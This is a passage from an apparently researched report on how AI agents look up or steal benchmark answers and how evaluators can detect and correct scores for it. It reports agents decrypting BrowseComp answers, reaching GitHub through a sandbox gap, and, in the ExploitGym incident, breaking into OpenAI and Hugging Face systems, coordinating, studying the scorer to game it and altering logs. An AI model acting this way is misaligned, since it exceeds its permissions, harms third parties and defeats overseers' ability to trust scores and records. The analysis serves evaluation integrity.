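The weights are also a poor guide to how hard an event is for agents. UIUCTF had the highest weight of the five live events, yet all six combinations solved at least one challenge there. Two of them solved none at CubeCTF, which had about a third of the weight, though it also had only half as many challenges.

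The choice of events can change an agent's score by more than CTFusion's gap. When Anthropic entered Claude in competitions in 2025, Claude solved no challenges in the qualifier for DEF CON, one of the hardest events, but solved 15 of 30 at an event run by Airbnb. A different set of live events could have made that gap much larger or reversed it.

### What adding web search changed

Lee and colleagues tested lookup more directly by adding a web search tool to D-CIPHER and running it on the archived challenges. The average success rate across the three models rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540.

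The challenges were the same in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain the increase. But a search tool also helps with legitimate research. On the challenge target_practice, the agent read general tutorials about attack techniques and then found the program's weakness on its own. D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without search, so the research may not have been necessary.

Lee and colleagues classed 71 cases in the logs as cheating attempts. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a write-up. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the flag from it. Changing the flags would have exposed the copying but not the use of write-ups.

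Lookup could account for the whole increase of 62 solves. Suppose that all 71 attempts led to separate solves, and that without lookup the agent would have solved 12.6 percent of those challenges, the same share as in the full set. Lookup would then have added

71 × (1 − 0.126) ≈ 62 solves.

The match is striking, but the first assumption is generous, because some attempts may have failed or several may have concerned the same challenge. If either happened, legitimate research or chance must explain part of the increase.

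The prompt also makes the lookup rate hard to apply elsewhere. It required every plan to begin with a web search, and its example plan included researching "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Lee and colleagues defend this because human contestants normally start the same way. But that search will often return a write-up of an archived challenge, which can't happen during a live event.

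Milner and colleagues object that CTFusion compares groups of attempts, so it can't show which individual solves an agent earned. In their own study of transcripts, only 62 to 87 percent of the flags agents found, depending on the benchmark, followed an attack that the transcript confirmed. The rest aren't all lookups, because an agent can sometimes read a flag from the challenge's files.

### Data that would separate the causes

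Testing the search tool on live challenges would show how much legitimate research helps, since there are no published solutions to find. An evaluator could then estimate the effect of lookup on the archive:

lookup ≈ gain from search on archived challenges − gain from search on live challenges.

For example, if search added 3 points on live challenges, about 8.5 of the 11.5 points it added on the archive would come from lookup, assuming that research helps equally with both sets.

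A cleaner test would be to run the same model on the same challenges twice, once during the event and again after write-ups appear. The difficulty and the model's memory stay the same, and the agent can do research both times, so any consistent rise in its score would come mainly from looking up the write-ups.

| Comparison | What the difference includes, apart from chance |
|---|---|
| Archived and live challenges, without web access | Memory and difficulty |
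| Archived challenges with and without search | Lookup and research |
| Live challenges with and without search | Research |
| The same challenges during the event and after write-ups appear, with search | Mainly lookup |

To repeat a challenge later, evaluators have to save its files and server software while the competition is running. Lee and colleagues found that 21 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench lacked essential files or depended on unreachable addresses. The model also has to remain available. Lee and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their test of prior knowledge because Anthropic had withdrawn the original version.

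Human solve rates could help account for the remaining differences in difficulty. Evaluators could compare old and live challenges that a similar share of teams had solved, which is more precise than using one weight for a whole event.

This is becoming harder because human teams now use AI too. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that solve times are falling and more teams are completing every challenge. A challenge that 20 percent of teams solve today with help from AI is probably harder than one that 20 percent solved in 2018 without it. Treating the two as equally difficult would exaggerate the gap. One solution is to rank human-only teams separately, as the Canadian competition HFCTF did in 2026 with its AI and No-AI scoreboards (dax, 2026, *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*). Solve rates from the No-AI teams would be a better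 baseline, if those teams followed the rule.

### Freshly collected coding tasks

SWE-rebench applies a similar idea to software by continually collecting recently fixed bugs. Its automated pipeline finds resolved GitHub issues, builds a container for each project and checks that the developers' fix passes the tests (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025). The leaderboard marks a model's result as potentially contaminated if it includes tasks from before the model's release.

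Unlike in live competitions, the solution to each of these tasks is already public when the task enters the benchmark, because the tests come from the change that fixed the bug. In the conference talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) reports that agents looked up such solutions.

When agents can use the web, comparing their scores on old and fresh coding tasks can hide lookup, because lookup may raise both scores. Blocking access to the fixes lets the comparison help estimate how much agents' memory of the fixes raises their scores, an effect that remains when old tasks are rerun with access blocked. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard disables web search for Claude Code and Codex. Another coding agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand.

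In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's March 2025 model solved 39.7 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3 percent of fresh SWE-rebench tasks from March and April. The gap may reflect differences in task quality as well as memory, because people removed unsuitable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relied on automatic checks. The model that judged whether a task's tests were sound agreed with human labels only 67 percent of the time.

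Comparing two models on both sets partly avoids this problem, since the difference in difficulty is the same for both models. DeepSeek's March model scored 4.5 points higher than its December predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from memory, although variation between runs could hide an improvement of two or three points on the fresh tasks.

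The main cost of using fresh tasks is a small sample. The leaderboard's February 2026 set had only 57 tasks, and its top 20 entries were within 7.3 points of one another, the equivalent of about four tasks. Suppose an agent can solve 60 percent of all tasks of this kind. The standard error from the selection of 57 tasks is about

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 57) ≈ 6.5 points.

The agent's score could easily be 13 points too high or too low. SWE-rebench runs each task five times, but repetition doesn't make the selection of tasks more representative. According to AI Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update included 110 tasks pooled from March to May. The larger sample reduces the likely error to about 9 points, but its oldest tasks are months old.

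Difficulty can also change from month to month. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9 percent in January 2026 and 58.5 percent in February. The February tasks were different, and the organizers had removed an 80-step limit and added descriptions of functions that some tests required. It is unclear from the two scores how much of the rise came from easier tasks rather than the organizers' changes.

Evaluators need a constant supply of fresh tasks because later models can train on the ones already published. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) records that the benchmark's developers had published 860 fresh tasks by June 2026. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes the same problem in security competitions, where challenges designed to resist AI become less effective once their write-ups enter training data.

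### Private tasks

Evaluators can keep a task useful for longer by never publishing its solution. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so an agent can't look them up there. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten points of the score.

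A task can also use public code if the requested change is new. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), software engineers wrote 100 change requests for open-source projects, along with private reference solutions. An agent can download the project but won't find a solution unless the project's developers have since made the same change.

Legal restrictions on reusing code are no substitute for keeping solutions private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) used legal protections and restricted access to reduce training contamination, but Jain and Dan and colleagues later showed that agents could still find the fixes for its public tasks online.

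The drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. Audits by Dan and colleagues flagged 200 of the 731 tasks for expert review. A private benchmark with as many faults could produce scores that are too low, and only its owner could find out why.

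In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The owner of a private benchmark could publish much of this audit trail without revealing the solutions.

Pigott releases 24 of the 100 tasks and holds back the other 76. Outsiders can inspect the released tasks, and evaluators can use the private ones as a control. If later agents improve much more on the released tasks than on the private ones, lookup or memorization is a likely cause, as long as the two groups are otherwise similar. With only 24 released tasks, a small difference could easily be due to chance.

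## Reported cases of agents seeking out the answers

Three incidents in 2026 show that an agent may still find a test's answers even when evaluators encrypt them or block most of the internet. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) covers one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and also mentions AISI's study of cheating. AISI ran each model hundreds of times, so it could calculate a cheating rate. But a single incident shows only that agents can do something, or that a safeguard can fail, not how often either happens.

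### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp's developers published its 1,266 questions and answers in encrypted form, which keeps search engines from showing them as readable text. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 as a team of agents, in which a coordinating agent with no tools of its own delegated each question to subagents that could search the web, open pages and run code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a question on which the team processed about 30 million tokens, in twelve languages, without finding the answer. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that the question came from a test because it was so oddly specific. It went through known benchmarks by name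 and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified BrowseComp, found the decryption method and the password in public code, and wrote a program to apply them. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decoded all 1,266 answers.

This happened on two questions. On one, the model confirmed the decoded answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, so a reviewer who read only the end of the transcript would have seen normal research. On the other, it submitted the decoded answer directly.

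Anthropic's first check for cheating missed these cases. A month after publishing the score, the company ran an improved detector, which flagged 11 of the team's answers. Nine came from ordinary leaks and two from the decoded file. Anthropic then corrected the score, lowering it by about a quarter of a point.

Another 16 attempts at the same strategy failed, for example because a website required a login. In four cases, the model searched only for the benchmark instead of the answer, and never gave a usable answer. Trying to look up the answer can therefore lower an agent's score, although the model might have failed those questions anyway.

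### Whether several agents look up more answers than one

The Decoder gives the rate of such cases as 0.87 percent with several agents and 0.24 percent with one. These percentages match Anthropic's counts of all unintended solutions the improved detector found, 11 and 3 out of 1,266. Decoding the answers was rarer, at 2 out of 1,266, or 0.16 percent. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.6 percent.

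Anthropic also ran the improved detector on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which allows a comparison.

| Model | Several agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 (0.87%) | 3 (0.24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 (0.87%) | 9 (0.71%) |

The difference for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that teams look up more answers. If each of its 14 cases had been equally likely in either set-up, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6 percent of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, the two set-ups hardly differ. The single-agent counts include only cases that Anthropic's earlier check missed, so the full single-agent counts may be higher.

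A team of agents may still be more likely to try something as laborious as decoding the answers, because it can keep searching for longer. Anthropic limited a single Opus 4.6 agent to 10 million tokens per question, so in the 30-million-token case it would have run out long before the team did. An evaluator who tests a model with a small token budget may therefore miss behaviour that appears with a large one.

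### What the encryption protected

*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, disputes that the model broke any encryption. It points out that the password is in the same public file as the encrypted answers, and that the code for decoding them is also public. It argues that the encryption only deterred casual reading and that Anthropic's account made a simple step sound like codebreaking. The post gives the model more credit for finding a copy in a readable format when its tool couldn't open the original. It also notes that real access controls worked, since login requirements blocked six attempts.

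The objection is correct that any competent programmer could have done the decoding. The incident still matters because the model worked out which benchmark it was taking from the style of the question, without being told.

Even weak encryption helps an evaluator distinguish deliberate lookups from accidental ones. Search agents often come across readable answers by accident, but decoding a file takes deliberate effort, so a decoded answer in a transcript leaves little doubt that the agent was looking for the answers to the test.

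Opus 4.6 was not disobeying instructions, because Anthropic had put no restrictions on how it could search. Anthropic does not treat the behaviour as an alignment failure. The incident shows that the model could find the answers to a test it had identified by itself, but it is unclear whether the model would have stopped if the prompt had forbidden looking them up.

### Kimi K3 and an open route to GitHub

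In August 2026, the US startup Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had looked up the solution to a security challenge. Frontier wrote that "the model didn't solve the task natively at all" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a few, including GitHub, so that agents could install software. The model checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's official repository from GitHub and read the solution.

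Frontier found this while testing the model on defensive security work. It recommends that evaluators audit an agent's commands and network traffic as well as the final score.

Frontier and AISI disagree about who was at fault. Frontier built its test with Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, and described the open route as a leak in the sandbox. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users have to configure Inspect's network access themselves. Frontier responded that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. These statements could both be true, since a user can leave a site reachable by accident. The validity of the score doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

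The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes in its subtitle that the model "didn't need to hack anything". "Broke out" is misleading, because the sandbox's settings permitted the connection. The incident shows that an agent can get around an otherwise strict block if a single approved site hosts the benchmark's solutions. It isn't evidence that Kimi K3 would attack a sandbox without such a gap.

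Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded more broadly that Kimi K3 seems to lack the internal guardrails of other models. One incident can't support this without a comparison in which other models had the same opportunity. Roth and colleagues' study of planted answers made such a comparison, and Kimi K3 had the lowest rate of the five agents when the prompt gave no warning. Kimi K3 might behave differently when the solution is on GitHub, but there is little reason to think it is unusually prone to looking up answers.

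Paganini suspects that other models are finding the same kind of gap without anyone noticing. This is plausible, but Frontier's incident can't show how many models do. Neither Paganini nor Ticong names the benchmark or gives the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 did this every time or once in a hundred attempts. It is also unclear whether Kimi K3 could have solved the challenge without the solution, as other agents often could in the coding studies.

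### The ExploitGym incident

The third incident was far more serious, because the agents broke into real systems. The ExploitGym benchmark gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. The instructions rule out other routes. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the benchmark on several models without direct internet access. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

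Agents got onto the internet anyway, broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and obtained private data. OpenAI had intended most of them to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages and began to cooperate.

Researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange of messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

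Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew then that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. Three days later, a security alert flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

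Neither company found the problem by looking at benchmark scores or reviewing transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and a detector usually does better on a case its developers already know.

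Earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and communicate with others, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. A detector is of little use unless its warnings reach someone who can stop the runs.

### Two explanations of why the agents did it

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident as an extreme attempt to look up answers. It wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In August, it still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

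Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had learned how to work out the flag for any of their tasks from public information. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would reject a flag if the agent had not used the intended vulnerability. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer checked this.

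The difference affects how to classify the incident, because taking a solution from a database is lookup, while studying the scorer to fool it is preparation for grader gaming. The agents' interest in the scorer explains why they kept going after they had the flags, which a search for answers does not. OpenAI's August account supports this part of the explanation, reporting that most agents already had the correct flag and that some continued attacking Hugging Face days after finding it.

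On July 9, however, an agent did look for an existing solution. It searched another company's cloud service, hoping that an earlier agent had solved its task there. A worked solution would have been more useful to the agent than a flag because it could also have shown how to use the intended vulnerability. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and there is no reason to expect that they all had the same motive.

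Wijk and colleagues had strong evidence about what the agents wrote, including their reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment, though it could remove non-public information from their report. The main weakness was the volume of material, which led them to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Some of the run records were also unreliable because agents had altered parts of them, so keeping logs out of an agent's reach guards against something agents have already done.

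### Impossible tasks and a misunderstood scorer

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident, 93 percent were among these 198.

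This fits the BrowseComp case, in which Opus 4.6 turned to the answer file only after a long, unsuccessful search. Gui and Roth and colleagues also found more attempts on harder tasks. In both incidents, the agents had large budgets and few legitimate ways to make progress.

The attack on Hugging Face did the most damage but did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's scorer differed from the one described online and did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent could therefore have passed by a much simpler shortcut, submitting the flag it had worked out from public information.

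Hiding the solutions more carefully would not have fixed either problem, because the agents could work out the flags without a copy and an impossible task has no real solution to hide. OpenAI is instead expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken or impossible task and for asking for clarification or stopping. Evaluators can also remove such tasks, or at least identify the ones nobody has solved and watch those runs more closely.

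The incident may also have made later lookups easier, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Another agent could find such a copy with an ordinary search until someone takes it down.

### Why incidents don't add up to a rate

Paganini mentions a website called Felony Bench that counts incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In August 2026, it listed seven each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta. A company that runs more tests, checks its logs more carefully or publishes more of what it finds will have more incidents on the list, so the counts shouldn't be read as a ranking of how the companies' models behave. Anthropic, for example, discovered the BrowseComp cases only because it went back to old runs with a better detector.

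OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were probably between 1 and 7 percent of the total. For estimating how often this happens, however, the 700 agents are closer to one event than to 700, because they did not act independently. Of 533 agents that were active in the exchange of messages during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Others read the messages and refused to take part. If the agents had been unable to communicate, far fewer might have attacked, or none.

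Reported incidents are useful for deciding what to look for. They suggest that it is sensible to include long failed runs in any sample of transcripts, especially on tasks that no model has solved. Reviewers often give priority to successful runs because only those can inflate a score, but this would have missed Opus 4.6's 16 failed attempts to reach the BrowseComp answers, which showed that its two successes were part of a pattern.

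An evaluator can also turn an incident into a controlled test. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. A rate measured in the original set-up would therefore poorly predict the same model's behavior in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop.

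## Correcting a score after a lookup is found

Once reviewers have confirmed that an agent looked up some solutions, the evaluator has to decide whether to leave the resulting passes as they are, count them as failures, drop the tasks from the score, or run the tasks again with the source blocked.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, 30 of them by lookup. Without the lookups, it would have solved 20 of those 30.

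| Rule | Calculation | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as passes | 80 / 100 | 80% | How often the agent passes when it can find published solutions |
| Count as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% | How often it passes without using one, though it could have |
| Drop the tasks | 50 / 70 | 71.4% | How often it passes the tasks it didn't look up |
| Rerun with the source blocked | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% | How often it passes when it has to solve every task itself |

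An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do by itself needs the last number, 70 percent. Leaving the passes in gives 80 percent, which is 10 points too high. Counting them as failures gives 50 percent, which is 20 points too low, because it treats the agent as unable to solve any task it looked up. These two scores are still useful as bounds, since the agent's unaided score should lie between them, apart from chance, if reviewers have found every lookup.

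Dropping the tasks comes close to the right answer here only because the agent would have solved a similar share of the looked-up tasks (67 percent) and the others (71 percent). In general,

error from dropping = share of tasks dropped × (pass rate on the remaining tasks − unaided pass rate on the dropped tasks).

In the example, the error is 0.3 × (71.4 − 66.7), or about 1.4 points. If the agent had looked up mainly hard tasks and could have solved only 5 of the 30 alone, its true score would be 55 percent, but dropping the tasks would still give 71.4 percent. In Jain's study, Opus 4.8 could solve about the same share of the looked-up tasks as of the rest, whereas Gui found that attempts were concentrated on hard problems. An evaluator can't assume that dropping the looked-up tasks will give an accurate score.

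Dropping tasks also makes agents harder to compare, because each agent is left with a different set. An agent that looks up the solution to every hard task will be graded only on easy ones. Comparing two agents only on tasks where neither looked up a solution avoids this, though those tasks may be easier than the full benchmark.

A rerun costs more, and the agent may fail some tasks by chance or find another copy of the solution. But reviewers' mistakes affect the score less. If the reviewers in the example had also wrongly flagged 10 legitimate passes, counting all flagged passes as failures would have lowered the score to 40 percent. In a rerun, the agent would probably pass most of those 10 again.

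CAISI suggests that evaluators discard the affected runs when violations are rare. This barely changes the score, even if the agent looked up solutions only to hard tasks. For example, dropping 3 tasks out of 1,000 can't change the score by more than about 0.3 points. When violations are common, CAISI suggests having a language model check every run and automatically mark violations as failures, so that a model can't raise its score by ignoring the rules. This is fair if the prompt stated the rule, but the score will reflect how well the model follows rules as well as how capable it is. On a test of dangerous skills, a score lowered in this way could make the model seem safer than it is.

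### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores

Anthropic used two of these rules when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026. For the single agent, it marked the three newly flagged answers incorrect without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For the team of agents, it added the leaks to its blocklist and reran the 11 flagged questions. The team answered 8 correctly again, so its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

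Both scores fell by three answers out of 1,266, even though the team had 11 flagged answers and the single agent had three. Anthropic published enough detail to calculate what the other rules would have given for the team:

| Rule | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Leave as passes | 86.81% |
| Count as failures | 85.94% |
| Drop the questions | 86.69% |
| Rerun with the leaks blocked | 86.57% |

The two rules give the team scores less than a point apart because it looked up fewer than 1 percent of the answers. But using different rules for the two set-ups slightly favours the team, whose corrected lead over the single agent is 2.84 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's looked-up answers incorrect, the lead would have been 2.21 points. If it had instead rerun the three questions whose answers the single agent looked up, the lead would have been between 2.60 and 2.84 points, depending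 on how many the agent answered correctly.

Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. The same chart shows how the score rises as the agent gets more tokens, and the scores at smaller token limits may still count solutions the agent looked up.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

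METR first estimates how long experts need for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

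METR flags possible cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to rescore them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
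| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. After discarding the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

The estimates are so far apart partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. An invented example with two task lengths shows how much those few can matter. If an agent passes 80 percent of its runs on 4-hour tasks and 40 percent on 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve gives a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the evaluator counts some cheating runs as passes and the second figure rises to 70 percent, the curve flattens and the time horizon rises to about 141 hours. With five long tasks and six runs of each, nine cheating runs would be enough to cause that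 change.

METR had already warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR (2026) also reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the tasks. For example, correcting a statistical error lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, far less than the effect of the cheating rule.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the most plausible, although it may be too low if GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

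These estimates cover all cheating, so their range doesn't measure score inflation from lookup alone. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which is lookup. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

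METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, instead of choosing one of the three estimates. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. If the model was close to other leading models, 270 hours is probably far too high.

### What a published score should state

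Readers can't check a corrected score unless they know how the evaluator arrived at it. For the invented agent with 80 passes, a short statement could cover the main points:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network access | Open in the original runs; only the model's own address in the reruns |
| Rules given to the agent | The prompt prohibited looking up solutions to the task |
| Review method | A language model read all 100 transcripts, and two people checked each flag |
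| Runs flagged | 34 passes, of which people confirmed 30 as lookups |
| Scoring rule | Reran the 30 tasks once with the source blocked; 20 passed, for a score of 70% |

Readers can use the counts to calculate the score under the other three rules. The review method matters because a careful reviewer finds more lookups and therefore reports a lower score. If the method isn't reported, a company that barely checked its transcripts could appear to have the better model. The rules in the prompt matter too, because models may interpret an ambiguous prompt differently.

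Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that whoever publishes a score has to supply this information. A benchmark's developers can check whether its questions appear in training data, but they can't promise that no agent will look up the answers, because that depends on each run's model, harness and network settings.

On the proposed disclosure form, evaluators state whether they restricted network access, removed leaked answers from the environment, reviewed the transcripts and monitored the sandbox for escapes. They can answer "unknown" but should give a reason. Because they have their own transcripts, an "unknown" about lookup usually means that they didn't check.

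The form gives no credit for telling the agent not to look for answers, because a guarantee can't depend on the tested model following instructions. That makes sense for deciding whether a lookup could have happened, but readers still need to see the prompt to judge whether the agent broke a rule.

The form combines lookup and sandbox escapes into a single status. In one of Angulo and colleagues' examples, the evaluator had switched off the network and reviewed the transcripts but had not monitored the sandbox boundary, so under their rules the status becomes "unknown". The ExploitGym incident shows why the boundary matters, but for an ordinary coding test, a reader would learn more from separate answers about lookup and escapes. The four controls also don't cover how the evaluator scored any lookups, so a report should add that.

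Few published scores come with this information. Two coders applied the form to the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. In 21 of these documents, the model could have reached an answer during the run. Only one of the 21 fully described the controls against this, and seven others mentioned some of them. These exact numbers are uncertain because the coders gave the same rating on this item to only 55 percent of the documents in the main round.

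Evaluators can also record more about each confirmed case. Shao and colleagues record how actively the agent used a leak separately from whether the leak made the score misleading. Separating the two helps when a harness supplies the answer, as ForgeCode's did, because the score is wrong even if the agent did nothing improper. They also record which part of the benchmark needs repair. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 checklist for benchmark developers, calls for evidence of how much any known flaw affects the results. For lookup, the best evidence would be the scores before and after a rerun.

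### Publishing transcripts

Even a detailed statement leaves readers relying on the evaluator's judgment. AISI, for example, manually reviews transcripts for all capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, but an outsider would need the transcripts to confirm this.

Published transcripts also let other people recheck old runs, as SWE-bench users did after they discovered its history leak. Commercial research agents usually return only a summary and a list of links, so Wang and colleagues, in their study of search agents, ask companies to also release the search queries, retrieved URLs and intermediate evidence.

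The main argument against publishing transcripts is that a transcript of a successful run contains a solution. A later agent could find it with a web search, and a later model could be trained on it. Publishing solution files, which make automated reviewers more accurate, carries the same risk.

The harm from publishing a transcript depends on what is already public. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are on GitHub, so another copy in a transcript does little harm. For a private benchmark, one published transcript can permanently spoil a task. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. If evaluators can't release any, they can describe their settings and how they reviewed the runs.

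Evaluators could also limit who sees transcripts by requiring readers to register and agree not to redistribute them, as Wang and colleagues recommend for benchmark questions.

A results table is safer still. If it lists each run's task, outcome and any confirmed lookup, outsiders can apply three of the four scoring rules without seeing a solution. METR already publishes its analysis code and raw data for its time horizons. But outsiders can't check the reviewers' judgments from a table alone, so at least one outsider still needs access to at least a sample of the transcripts.
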